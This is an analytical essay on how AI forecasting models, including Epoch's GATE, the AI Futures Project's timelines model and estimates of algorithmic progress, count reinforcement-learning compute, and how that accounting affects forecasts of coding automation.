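Davidson's model doesn't treat RL separately. It counts RL compute as part of the largest training run, so a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining move a developer equally far across the FLOP gap, and any improvement in RL methods has to count as software progress. This could be a problem for the FLOP gap in particular, because RL works best when a program can check the answers. RL might bring forward the automation of coding and maths while doing less for tasks that are hard to grade. In that case, the 20% milestone would arrive earlier than the total compute suggests,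 but the 100% milestone wouldn't. With only one scale of effective compute, the model can only represent this as a wider gap, and the right width would change with RL's share of the compute.

### How GATE counts training compute

GATE takes its main ideas from Cotra and Davidson and expresses them as equations. It models a planner who runs the whole world economy and tries to maximise people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides effective compute between training and inference.

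The size of the largest training run, C_T, follows a very simple rule:

dC_T/dt = D(t)

D(t) is the effective compute that the planner allocates to training at time t, and C_T is the running total. In reality, developers train models in separate runs. *GATE* defends the simplification on the grounds that training budgets grow exponentially, so the most recent compute makes up most of the total.

They also note in a footnote that developers already train in several phases: pretraining, generating synthetic data and training on it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RL in which the reward reflects people's ratings of the model's answers), specialised training for particular tasks, and continuous updates. They consider it reasonable to treat all of this as one continuous run. They don't mention RL on reasoning tasks by name, but it clearly belongs on the list.

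GATE therefore uses the generic formula. If p and r are the physical compute going into pretraining and RL at any moment, and S is software efficiency, the rule is equivalent to

dC_T/dt = S(t) × (p(t) + r(t))

The planner can choose how much to train but not how to divide training between pretraining and RL, and the division would not affect the planner's objective.

Because C_T is a running total in GATE, it also includes the RL compute a laboratory spent on old models, even though the laboratory has to do the RL again when it pretrains a new base model. This hardly matters while growth is fast. If D grows twelvefold a year, about 92% of C_T comes from the latest year. If D only doubled each year, half of C_T would come from the latest year, and the rest would be compute that developers had spent on older models.

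### Software efficiency in GATE

The planner can raise S by investing in software research, which makes each FLOP more effective by the same factor for pretraining, RL and running finished models, whereas better chips only help with new purchases. S grows faster with more research spending, but its growth slows as the easiest improvements run out and as S approaches a ceiling.

A single multiplier can't represent an improvement that helps only RL. Suppose RL makes up 20% of training compute, RL and pretraining compute add together, and a new method doubles what each FLOP of RL achieves. Effective training compute rises by a factor of 1.2. To match this, a GATE user would have to raise S by 20%, which would also give the world 20% more effective compute for running AI models, even though running them had become no more efficient.

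By default, GATE's software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year. This is in line with the studies cited in the GATE paper, which found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8 to 16 months in image recognition and language modelling. Those studies predate the first reasoning models, so the software trend doesn't include the gains from such models. This makes the default settings fairly consistent, since GATE already counts RL compute as compute. A user who raised the growth rate to match faster progress since 2024 would count some of the gains twice.

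### From compute to automated tasks

GATE converts effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do. It ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and uses a function with three parts:

- Up to some threshold of effective compute, AI can do 10% of tasks, which is the authors' estimate for the start of the simulation.
- Above the threshold, the share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute.
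- At T, which is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP by default, it reaches 100%.

The distance between the threshold and T is GATE's version of Davidson's FLOP gap. GATE sets it to 55% of the distance in OOMs between T and the largest training run at the start (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). This makes the gap about 5.9 OOMs and puts the threshold near 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each OOM above the threshold adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks.

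For this purpose, GATE uses a larger number than C_T, because a model can do more if it gets more compute while it works:

C_(T+ι) = C_T × ι^(1/m)

The inference multiplier, ι (iota), is how many times more compute a model can use on a task, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. In the paper's example, the largest training run is 10³⁰ FLOP, ι is 100 and m is 2. Since 100^(1/2) is 10, the system counts as having been trained with 10³¹ FLOP.

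In GATE, if a task calls for a model with ten times the training compute of the best one available, AI needs 10^m times the minimum runtime compute to do it, or 100 times at m = 2. AI could then do the task, but the planner may prefer to leave it to people until a bigger model can do it with less compute.

Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives reasoning models as an example of automating more tasks by using more compute during inference. GATE therefore counts the RL that taught a model to reason in D(t), along with all other training, and the long reasoning the model does for users in ι.

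Compute counts as training if its purpose is to produce a better model, so RL compute counts even though most of the chip time goes to running the model. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes inference that improves a model's performance when customers use it from inference that is part of training inside the lab.

That is a sensible way to do the accounting, but it leaves out RL's effect on the returns to inference. RL is a large part of what makes long reasoning worthwhile, yet in GATE, m and the maximum value of ι are constants that don't depend on how the model was trained. If RL lowered m from 2 to 1.4 for a model using 100 times more inference than usual, the inference term would rise from 10 to about 27, a gain of 0.43 OOM. Since GATE can't attribute this gain to RL, a user who wanted to match it would have to change m by hand or raise S.

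The choice of m matters a great deal. The table below applies GATE's default settings, including a maximum inference multiplier of 10⁵, to a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP.

| m | Counts as a training run of | Share of tasks AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| No extra inference | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10% |
| 4 | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| 2 (default) | 3 × 10³² FLOP | 39% |
| 1.4 | 4 × 10³³ FLOP | 56% |
| 1 | 10³⁵ FLOP | 77% |

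The allowed values run from 1 to 4, so the same model could do anywhere from 20% to 77% of tasks. Doubling the training compute would add only about 5 percentage points.

### Where the value of m comes from

The default comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written at Epoch more than a year before OpenAI released o1. The paper examines five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute at the same performance, and estimates the trade-off for the four with enough data. The last column below divides each technique's maximum range for inference by its maximum range for training, which gives a rough value of m.

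| Technique | Range in training (OOMs) | Range in inference (OOMs) | Rough m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Searching more moves ahead in a game | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Removing unimportant parameters and retraining | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Generating many answers, when checking them is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Generating many answers, when checking them is cheap | 3 | 6 | 2 |
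| Writing out a chain of thought before answering | not estimated | not estimated | unknown |

Training smaller models and removing parameters both reduce inference compute but require more training compute. They can't save training compute by using more inference, because developers already use about as little training compute as the techniques allow. The rows on generating many answers are more relevant to GATE's ι and give values of 1.45 and 2.

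The value of 2 is uncertain because Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending a curve to twice the range of the data they fitted it to. They also noted that the benefit of extra answers eventually levelled off on an easier maths test.

Chain of thought is the technique closest to what reasoning models do, but Villalobos and Atkinson found little data on how its benefits scale, because at the time people mostly either used it or didn't. Reasoning models now have adjustable effort levels, which removes that obstacle.

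The only RL-trained models in the study were versions of AlphaZero, which learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves. For weak players, saving one OOM of training took about 1.6 OOMs of extra search. For strong players, saving 1.6 OOMs of training took 1.1 OOMs of extra search, so m fell to about 0.7. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared. So m varied even for one kind of model playing one game. The Hex results are also weak evidence about language models, because AlphaZero has no pretraining stage.

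GATE's formula also simplifies the exchange rate between training and inference compute. It has the same form as a CES function with σ = 1, with training compute and the inference multiplier as inputs, plus a cap on the multiplier. Each OOM of inference is worth the same up to the cap, and inference beyond the cap adds nothing. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the exchange rate usually varies along a technique's range. They thought a CES function could describe techniques whose range stays constant as models grow, but that other functions would fit those whose range shrinks or grows.

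### Does m fit models trained with RL?

Apart from the Hex programs, the training compute in the 2023 study was essentially pretraining compute. Forethought's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explicitly refers to pretraining, summarising the research as showing that one order of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute is often worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining compute. GATE applies the same exchange rate to total training compute. If a developer doubles its total by adding RL, there is no particular reason to think that the rate still holds.

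RL could change the rate in either direction. It seems to make long reasoning more useful, which would lower m. But it may also make repeated attempts less useful, because a model that usually gets the answer right on the first attempt has less to gain from more attempts. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL helped the chess models much less when they had 16 tries at each puzzle. Villalobos and Atkinson's language-model data on extra inference came from repeated attempts, so their figures may overstate how much these help RL-trained models while leaving out the benefit of longer reasoning.

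*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checks the trade-off between training and inference compute against public test results for real models, including reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper concludes that using one OOM less training compute requires about 1.4 OOMs more inference compute, in line with the 2023 estimate.

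The token counts don't quite support 1.4, because 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 OOMs. They also count tokens, while GATE's runtime compute is in FLOP. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute for one inference is close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, the model with less training uses about a third as much compute per token, so its total inference compute is only about 4.5 times as much, or 0.66 OOM more. That would put m at about 0.7, below the bottom of GATE's range.

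This is too little evidence to replace GATE's default with 0.7. It is one score on one test, the training figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and the models with more training compute may also be newer and have better software. Ruiloba Portilla lists the shortage of data as his main limitation. Because he uses a single total for training compute, he can't tell whether a model with more RL gains more from each extra token than a model with more pretraining.

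His other results suggest that no single value of m would be right. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times more training compute for the larger one. The larger model gained about five times more from extra inference on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of AI agents. But under GATE's formula, the same increase in inference adds the same number of OOMs of effective compute to both models on every task.

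The cap on inference may also be rising. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens. That number generally grew over time, but GATE's cap is constant at 10⁵. Anyone who lowers m on the basis of newer data should probably lower the cap too. If m were 1 and the cap stayed at 10⁵, the largest training run at the start of the simulation would count as 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is already past the threshold where AI starts to automate more of the economy.

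### Limitations that GATE's authors acknowledge

Several of the simplifications that *GATE* acknowledges matter especially for RL. One is its use of a single measure of effective compute, which can't distinguish improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from breakthroughs that create new ones, so important thresholds could arrive earlier or later than *GATE* predicts. Using RL to train models to reason arguably brought both kinds of progress, since reasoning models solved problems that earlier models couldn't and also matched earlier models that had used more training compute.

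They also note that some training steps have to happen one after another, however many chips a developer has. This probably matters more for RL than for pretraining, because a model can't learn from an attempt until it has finished writing it, which takes longer for longer tasks.

GATE also leaves out data. The GATE paper says this could make its timelines too optimistic if data runs short while compute is plentiful, and that the problem would probably be worst for complex tasks that need physical experiments. For RL, the scarce data would be tasks with reliable ways to score the answers. GATE's planner never has to pay for these tasks, so extra training compute is always useful in the model.

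With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Omitting progress in other technologies lowers GATE's growth estimates, while assuming that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment inflates them. Epoch recommends using the results to understand general dynamics, not as precise predictions.

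When it announced GATE, Epoch AI promised a follow-up paper analyzing the model's predictions in more detail. The online documentation mentions no revision to how GATE counts training, and still describes a world in which AI improves only through more physical compute and better algorithms. Users can change T, m, the cap on inference and the growth of software efficiency, but they cannot set how much a FLOP of RL counts.

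## The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company automates AI research during 2027, along with supplements that forecast compute, timelines and takeoff. In December 2025 the group replaced the timelines and takeoff supplements with a single model, and it revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

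Like GATE, the December model multiplies training compute by software efficiency and compares the result with a requirement. The group sets that requirement by extending the trend in AI's time horizon on coding tasks, rather than deriving it from brains or text prediction. That trend sped up in the same years that developers were scaling up RL, so RL has a large influence on this forecast even though the model has no variable for it.

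### The compute split in AI 2027

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), one of the supplements, estimates how a leading AI company divides its compute, using OpenAI as the example for 2024. Dean gives pretraining and post-training as shares of training compute, but the table shows them as percentages of the company's total compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
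| Pretraining | 24 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Post-training | 16 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
| Generating synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Post-training, which Dean describes as mainly RL for reasoning and agency, catches up with pretraining in 2025 and passes it in 2026. In 2027 the company does no large pretraining runs and keeps post-training the model it pretrained in 2026. Based on Dean's totals, post-training compute grows from about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026 to 2.5 × 10²⁸ in 2027, while pretraining compute falls from 6 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷.

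Synthetic data arguably belongs with RL. In the process Dean has in mind, a model writes many attempts, a grader filters them, and a reasoning model such as o1 trains on the rest. This is close to the RL loop. If synthetic data counts as post-training, then post-training took 36% of compute in 2024 and pretraining took 24%.

Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and there is reason to doubt the early figures. He estimates that 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to training runs and 4% to experiments, whereas Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of its research and development compute spending. The gap is large, though the categories don't match exactly because Dean's training runs may include some that never led to a release.

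The FLOP totals also assume that chips achieve 30% of their peak speed on every kind of work. At the midpoint of Denain and Wu's range for RL, the same number of chips would perform less than half the post-training FLOP that Dean's method gives.

The split doesn't seem to have affected the timelines forecast published with it. Dean notes that the usage figures depend on the rapid progress in the scenario, so the scenario mostly influenced the split rather than the reverse. The group also explained later that labour was the only input to software progress in its April 2025 model. Total compute mattered in that model but its allocation didn't, so neither raising the share for experiments from 6% to 35% nor moving compute from pretraining to RL could speed up progress.

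With median settings, one version of the old model predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, or in September 2028 if time horizons grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031 for the same milestone. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's announcement of the new model, the five-year difference from the earlier date comes from:

- about two years from smaller speed-ups by AI before it can do all the coding
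- about one year from new parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons
- about one year from slower projected growth in compute and staff
- about one year from counting experiment compute as an input to research

None of these changes concerns how a company divides training between pretraining and RL.

### The December 2025 model step by step

The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's compute. The model works as a loop. The steps below follow a summary of the equations that a reader posted beneath the announcement after talking to two of the builders for about an hour.

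1. The company puts a fixed share of its compute into training, another into experiments and another into running AI coders.
2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency: E = C_train × S.
3. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with E along an S-shaped curve, and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder requirement.
4. Human and AI coders together produce coding labour, L. A CES function combines the different tasks with ρ = −2, which means σ is about 0.33. Tasks that AI can't do yet therefore hold back the whole project.
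5. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through, X. This is another CES function, with ρ = −0.155, or σ of about 0.87.
6. Research effort, RE, is X multiplied by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
7. Research effort raises software efficiency: dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE. Higher S raises E, and the loop starts again.

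Each input to X has diminishing returns. The model raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65 and coding labour to the power of about 0.5, so ten times as much compute counts as 4.5 times as much, and ten times as many coders count as about 3.2 times as many.

The parameter β sets how much harder research gets as software improves. Dividing the last equation by S gives a growth rate of RE / S^β. If β were 1, a company would have to triple its research effort every year to keep tripling S every year. After AI takes over coding, whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

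The equations have terms for three uses of compute but none for RL. RL on a model the company plans to release is part of C_train, and RL in a research project is part of experiment compute. If the company moved half of its pretraining compute to RL, C_train, S, E and the forecast would stay the same.

A reader who summarised the model's equations asked why it assumes fixed shares of compute instead of letting the company choose the best ones. One of the model's builders replied that it wasn't clear what "best" should mean. A company trying to maximise its effective compute by the end of the year would put all its compute into experiments and later switch it all to training, which isn't realistic. The same difficulty would come up if the model optimised the split between pretraining and RL.

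### How the time-horizon trend sets the requirement

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on a set of software tasks and plots them against release date. The AI Futures Project's model requires an estimate of the effective compute, E, needed for an Automated Coder. To get it, the project first runs the model without any help from AI in research, which gives a value of E for each date. It matches those values to METR's time horizons to get a trend of time horizon against E. It then extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, and reads off E.

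An example with made-up starting values shows the effect of the doubling time. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today, an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), and effective compute grows tenfold a year without AI's help. The horizon has to double 11 times. The table shows how many OOMs of effective compute that takes.

| Present doubling time | Every doubling takes the same compute | Each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
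|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The right-hand column shows what the group calls superexponential growth. The group prefers this assumption because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and an exponential trend would never reach that point.

A faster doubling time lowers the estimated effective compute an Automated Coder needs by just over a quarter in both columns. If RL sped up the trend, then RL lowers this estimate. The reader who summarised the equations lists the present doubling time among the three settings that most affect the arrival date, along with how superexponential the trend is and the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

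The builders have disagreed about that last setting by more than five doublings. In December, Kokotajlo put it at three years, while Lifland estimated around 125 years to account for benchmark tasks being easier than real work.

With this method of calibration, the forecast time is the same whether RL's gains are counted as compute or as software progress, as long as the trend continues. In the example, 3.7 OOMs at one OOM a year takes 3.7 years. If the forecasters had instead credited software with more of the gains from RL and concluded that effective compute grows by 1.5 OOMs a year, the requirement would be 5.5 OOMs, which also takes 3.7 years.

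How RL's gains are counted matters when growth in compute slows. If physical compute provides 0.6 OOM a year in both cases and its growth then halves, effective compute would grow by 0.7 OOM a year instead of 1.0 in the first case, and by 1.2 instead of 1.5 in the second. Ignoring the slowdown's effect on experiments, the Automated Coder would arrive after 5.2 years in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Counting RL's gains as software progress makes the forecast less sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth, even though RL needs a lot of compute.

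Neither way of counting helps if the doubling time was only temporarily short. If forecasters measure it at 4 months and it goes back to 5.5 right after, they will expect the Automated Coder in 3.7 years when it will take 5.

### Where reinforcement learning enters

According to the same summary, the model defines effective compute (E) as the training compute that today's training process would need to match the frontier models of a given date. One of the model's builders wrote that the team would like to interpret E as abstract capability, and mentioned Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So E measures AI capability in units of compute.

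The definition leaves unclear how to count RL, because today's training process includes some RL. On one reading, a tenfold increase in effective compute means ten times more pretraining and ten times more RL. A developer that increased only its RL would then have changed the process, and the gain would count as software progress. On another reading, "training compute" is a total that a developer can divide however it likes. The model is compatible with either reading because it doesn't track the proportions of pretraining and RL.

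The builders also don't distinguish the stages when they discuss physical training compute. In the reply about fixed shares, one builder suggested that a company's training budget could be its total chips, multiplied by the fraction in its largest training system and by the fraction of the year that system spends training models for release. A company with a million chips that puts 40% of them in one system and trains on it for four months would have a budget of about 133,000 chips, averaged over the year. This formula would count RL in that system in full. But much of RL consists of running the model, which a company can do on chips elsewhere, and the formula would leave those chips out.

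The AI Futures Project measures compute in H100-equivalent chips, so an hour of RL on a chip counts the same as an hour of pretraining, although the chip performs fewer operations during RL. The models in the previous section instead count a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pretraining. Both approaches treat RL and pretraining compute as interchangeable, but at different exchange rates.

RL can affect the forecast in three places:

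- C_train includes the chips used for RL on models that the company releases.
- S starts with a growth rate that the forecasters estimate for 2024. If the estimate includes the gains from the first reasoning models, then it includes gains from RL.
- The present doubling time reflects everything that has made models better at METR's tasks, including RL.

The second matters because software provides most of the progress towards AGI in most of the group's simulations. After the starting point, S grows only through research effort. If S grew quickly in 2024 because developers bought a lot more RL compute, the model counts that growth as a result of research and projects that more research will produce similar growth.

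The model also has no separate input for data, which for RL mostly means tasks and ways to grade them. Lifland wrote that the model implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032, partly because he guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines a bit.

### Kokotajlo on the speed-up since 2024

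When the group announced the model, METR's trend had been steeper since 2024 than before. Kokotajlo considered two explanations. One was that the long-predicted superexponential growth had begun, which would mean much earlier dates. The other was that companies had started scaling up RL a lot in 2024 and wouldn't be able to keep up that pace.

He leaned towards the second explanation for two reasons. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects it to be superexponential. And as RL becomes most of training compute, developers will run into "headwinds", so progress should slow towards its long-run average, "starting about now". He considered the first explanation plausible but not likely. He thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

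This applies the RL runway argument from the first section to a forecast. But Kokotajlo didn't add a slowdown in RL to the model, which has no setting for one. With his settings, the model gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to 2030 because he thought he should err towards longer timelines. He gave no figure for how much of that one-year shift was due to RL.

He reported that if the trend is purely exponential rather than superexponential, and his other settings are unchanged, the model's date for an Automated Coder is 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which he said seems to characterise "the RL era", the date is 2030. He wasn't sure he should keep the other settings fixed, because someone who believes in an exponential trend should probably also choose a different horizon requirement.

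So the forecast shifts by four years depending on whether the pace of the RL era lasts. If it slows, as Kokotajlo expects, 2034 is closer to what an exponential trend implies. It may still be too early, because it assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months, which is faster than the long-run average he expects progress to return to. His own median is much earlier than 2034 because he expects doublings to get easier.

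Kokotajlo also thought that scaled-up versions of current systems could plausibly automate almost all of AI research if developers trained them on environments several OOMs more diverse, many of them with tasks several OOMs longer. That would take a lot of RL compute, because training on longer tasks takes more compute, an effect that Cotra's effective horizon length was meant to capture. The AI Futures Model leaves this effect out, so each increase in time horizon doesn't take more compute as the training tasks get longer, and takes less if growth is superexponential.

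### The objection that the speed-up is temporary

One commenter on the announcement argued that the group hadn't addressed the possibility that the acceleration was temporary. He suggested that companies had been scaling up methods that are expensive to scale, but from very low starting points, so the early gains were cheap. His main evidence was that progress on Epoch's Capabilities Index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in 2024, at least 18 months before he thought AI coding tools were helping researchers. He concluded that AI's contribution to research couldn't explain the change.

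He named RL as one of the methods, and cited Ord's estimate that developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He also mentioned paying experts to write training data, which he considered a one-off improvement. Another method he mentioned was using more compute to answer each question, which raises the cost of each use.

Lifland replied that his uncertainty about the present doubling time basically covers this. His median was 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, so he had already assumed that some of the speed-up wouldn't last. He agreed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research much, and with his settings it made software research only about 1.1 times faster. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 to argue that, on hard tasks, no practical amount of extra compute spent on answering questions can replace several orders of magnitude of effective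 compute. He would assume a slower doubling time if he thought this extra compute explained much of the recent progress.

Lifland accounts for a possible slowdown by using a longer median doubling time across his simulations. It's reasonable to be unsure about the doubling time, and the longer median does move the forecast in the right direction, but a single doubling time can't represent progress that is fast now and slower later. If RL is the cause, the slowdown should come when RL takes up most of training compute, and outsiders can estimate roughly when that happens. Lifland's approach gives about the right average if he has chosen the right median, but he can't use it to judge whether new data on RL's share of compute should change his forecast.

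Another commenter argued that developers had only paused their increases in pretraining while they scaled up RL, and would resume them with larger data centres, which would soften the slowdown. The original commenter replied that models have probably stayed about the same size since GPT-4, perhaps because developers lack enough high-quality text.

Another commenter questioned the calibration because he thought time horizons would follow a straight line against calendar time better than against effective compute, at least until AI speeds up research massively. He reasoned that helpful and harmful effects tend to cancel out. In his chart of semiconductor progress up to 2010, a line against time fitted slightly better than one against cumulative investment. Someone asked in reply why a moderate fall in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive one would break it. A commenter also cited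 a study of 62 technologies in which costs followed cumulative production slightly better than time. If the straight line against time is right, the RL slowdown may never show up, because something else will replace RL as the source of growth.

A third objection, which a commenter raised about superexponential growth, also applies to RL. He pointed out that time horizons could rise faster per OOM of effective compute without reducing the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. If RL made AIs much better at coding tasks that METR can grade, but only a little better at the rest of a software engineer's job, the time horizon trend would get steeper. The forecasting model would then lower the compute requirement as if both kinds of skill had improved equally. One of the model's builders replied that a very long time horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. He also noted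 that users can add a gap of extra effective compute after an AI reaches the required horizon. Someone who thinks RL inflates time horizons could use that gap, but would have to guess its size.

### The 2026 updates

In the first update, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimate of the present doubling time and moved their medians for the Automated Coder by well over a year.

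| | Doubling time, December 2025 | Doubling time, April 2026 | Median before the update | Median after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The group gave three reasons for the new doubling times. The trend was faster on a new version of METR's task suite. New models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend since 2024. The group had also analysed the existing data further. Kokotajlo also cut his horizon requirement from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

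The new doubling times removed most of the allowance Lifland had described in December. His median had been about a month and a half longer than the recent four-month trend, and now it was only half a month longer. Kokotajlo's margin disappeared. If the speed-up since 2024 came from scaling RL and is about to end, the April forecasts are more likely than the December ones to overestimate the pace of progress.

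The group had new evidence, because the slowdown that Kokotajlo expected hadn't arrived, but this is only a weak test of his explanation. Only one of the three models the group named, Opus 4.6, came out after he wrote that progress should slow "starting about now". A developer that still used well under half of its compute for RL could also have kept scaling RL compute quickly for several more months.

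In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and a bigger change in method. They wrote that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a way to set the requirement. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

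The AI Futures Project prefers to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder by extrapolating coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies. It estimates how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles, then extends that trend to the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift − 1 is 0.5. It has to double six times to reach 32, an uplift of 33, which would take two years at a doubling time of four months.

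Kokotajlo had wanted to use uplift in December but lacked a series of good studies. Uplift has an advantage over time horizons because it measures the effect on real work, which is what the forecast is about. If RL helps more with benchmark tasks than with engineering, an uplift trend will reflect that.

But an uplift trend doesn't help separate RL from other causes of progress, and it may be worse for this than a time-horizon trend. METR's time horizons go back far enough to compare progress before and after 2024. Useful measurements of coding uplift come almost entirely from the period when developers were scaling up RL, so there is no slower, earlier trend to compare them with. If developers run out of room to scale up RL, forecasters who use uplift will have the same problem as those who use time horizons, with less warning.

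The August model still doesn't include RL as an input. The AI Futures Project lists three things that change the growth rate of effective compute in the full model: AI automating research, trends in human labour, and trends in compute. A fall in RL's growth rate isn't on the list, so a user who expects one has to enter it indirectly, through a longer doubling time or slower growth in total compute.

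The group's forecasts moved again in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times faster, which puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI progress. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

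The 80% matters a lot for how the model treats RL. An acceleration that comes from AI's own research feeds back into S and compounds. If part of it came from developers putting more compute into RL, that part should fade as RL's share of compute stops growing. The two look the same, at least for a while, in a measure of how fast capabilities are improving. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's guess that most of the acceleration comes from AI, and METR gives a wide range for how large the acceleration is.

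In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam questioned the time-horizon trend using data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He found much shorter horizons on real research work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predict.

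Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. RL also works best on such tasks. If developers train on tasks that resemble the benchmark, time horizons will rise faster than the ability to do messier work. Four months of data from one company can't show that this is happening, and Naam leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. If it is happening, the AI Futures Model would set its requirement too low, and the optional gap in effective compute is the only setting that addresses this directly.

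## How reinforcement learning gains enter estimates of algorithmic progress

Every forecasting model described so far needs a figure for software efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers measure how much AI models have improved, estimate how much of that came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to software. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that doesn't come from added labour and capital.

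What most people call algorithmic progress also includes gains from better data. Whether it includes gains from reinforcement learning (RL) depends on how researchers measure capability, since RL improves some measures and not others. It also depends on which compute they count, because any compute they leave out makes software progress look larger than it is.

### Compute needed for a fixed prediction error

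*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It uses test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute later models needed to predict the same texts equally well.

They started from the scaling law that the Direct Approach uses, in which prediction error depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens of training text, D. They then assumed that better software makes each parameter and each token count for more every year:

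N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

The variable t is the number of years since a reference date, and the growth rates g_N and g_D are estimated from the data. Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so software efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which forecasters usually round to 3.

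RL has almost no effect on Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimate measures how well models predict Wikipedia articles, and training a model to score well on tasks doesn't necessarily improve that. Ho and colleagues also deliberately excluded post-training, so their compute figure covers only pretraining. Distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs, could raise the estimate, because the larger model's compute isn't counted and the method can't separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data.

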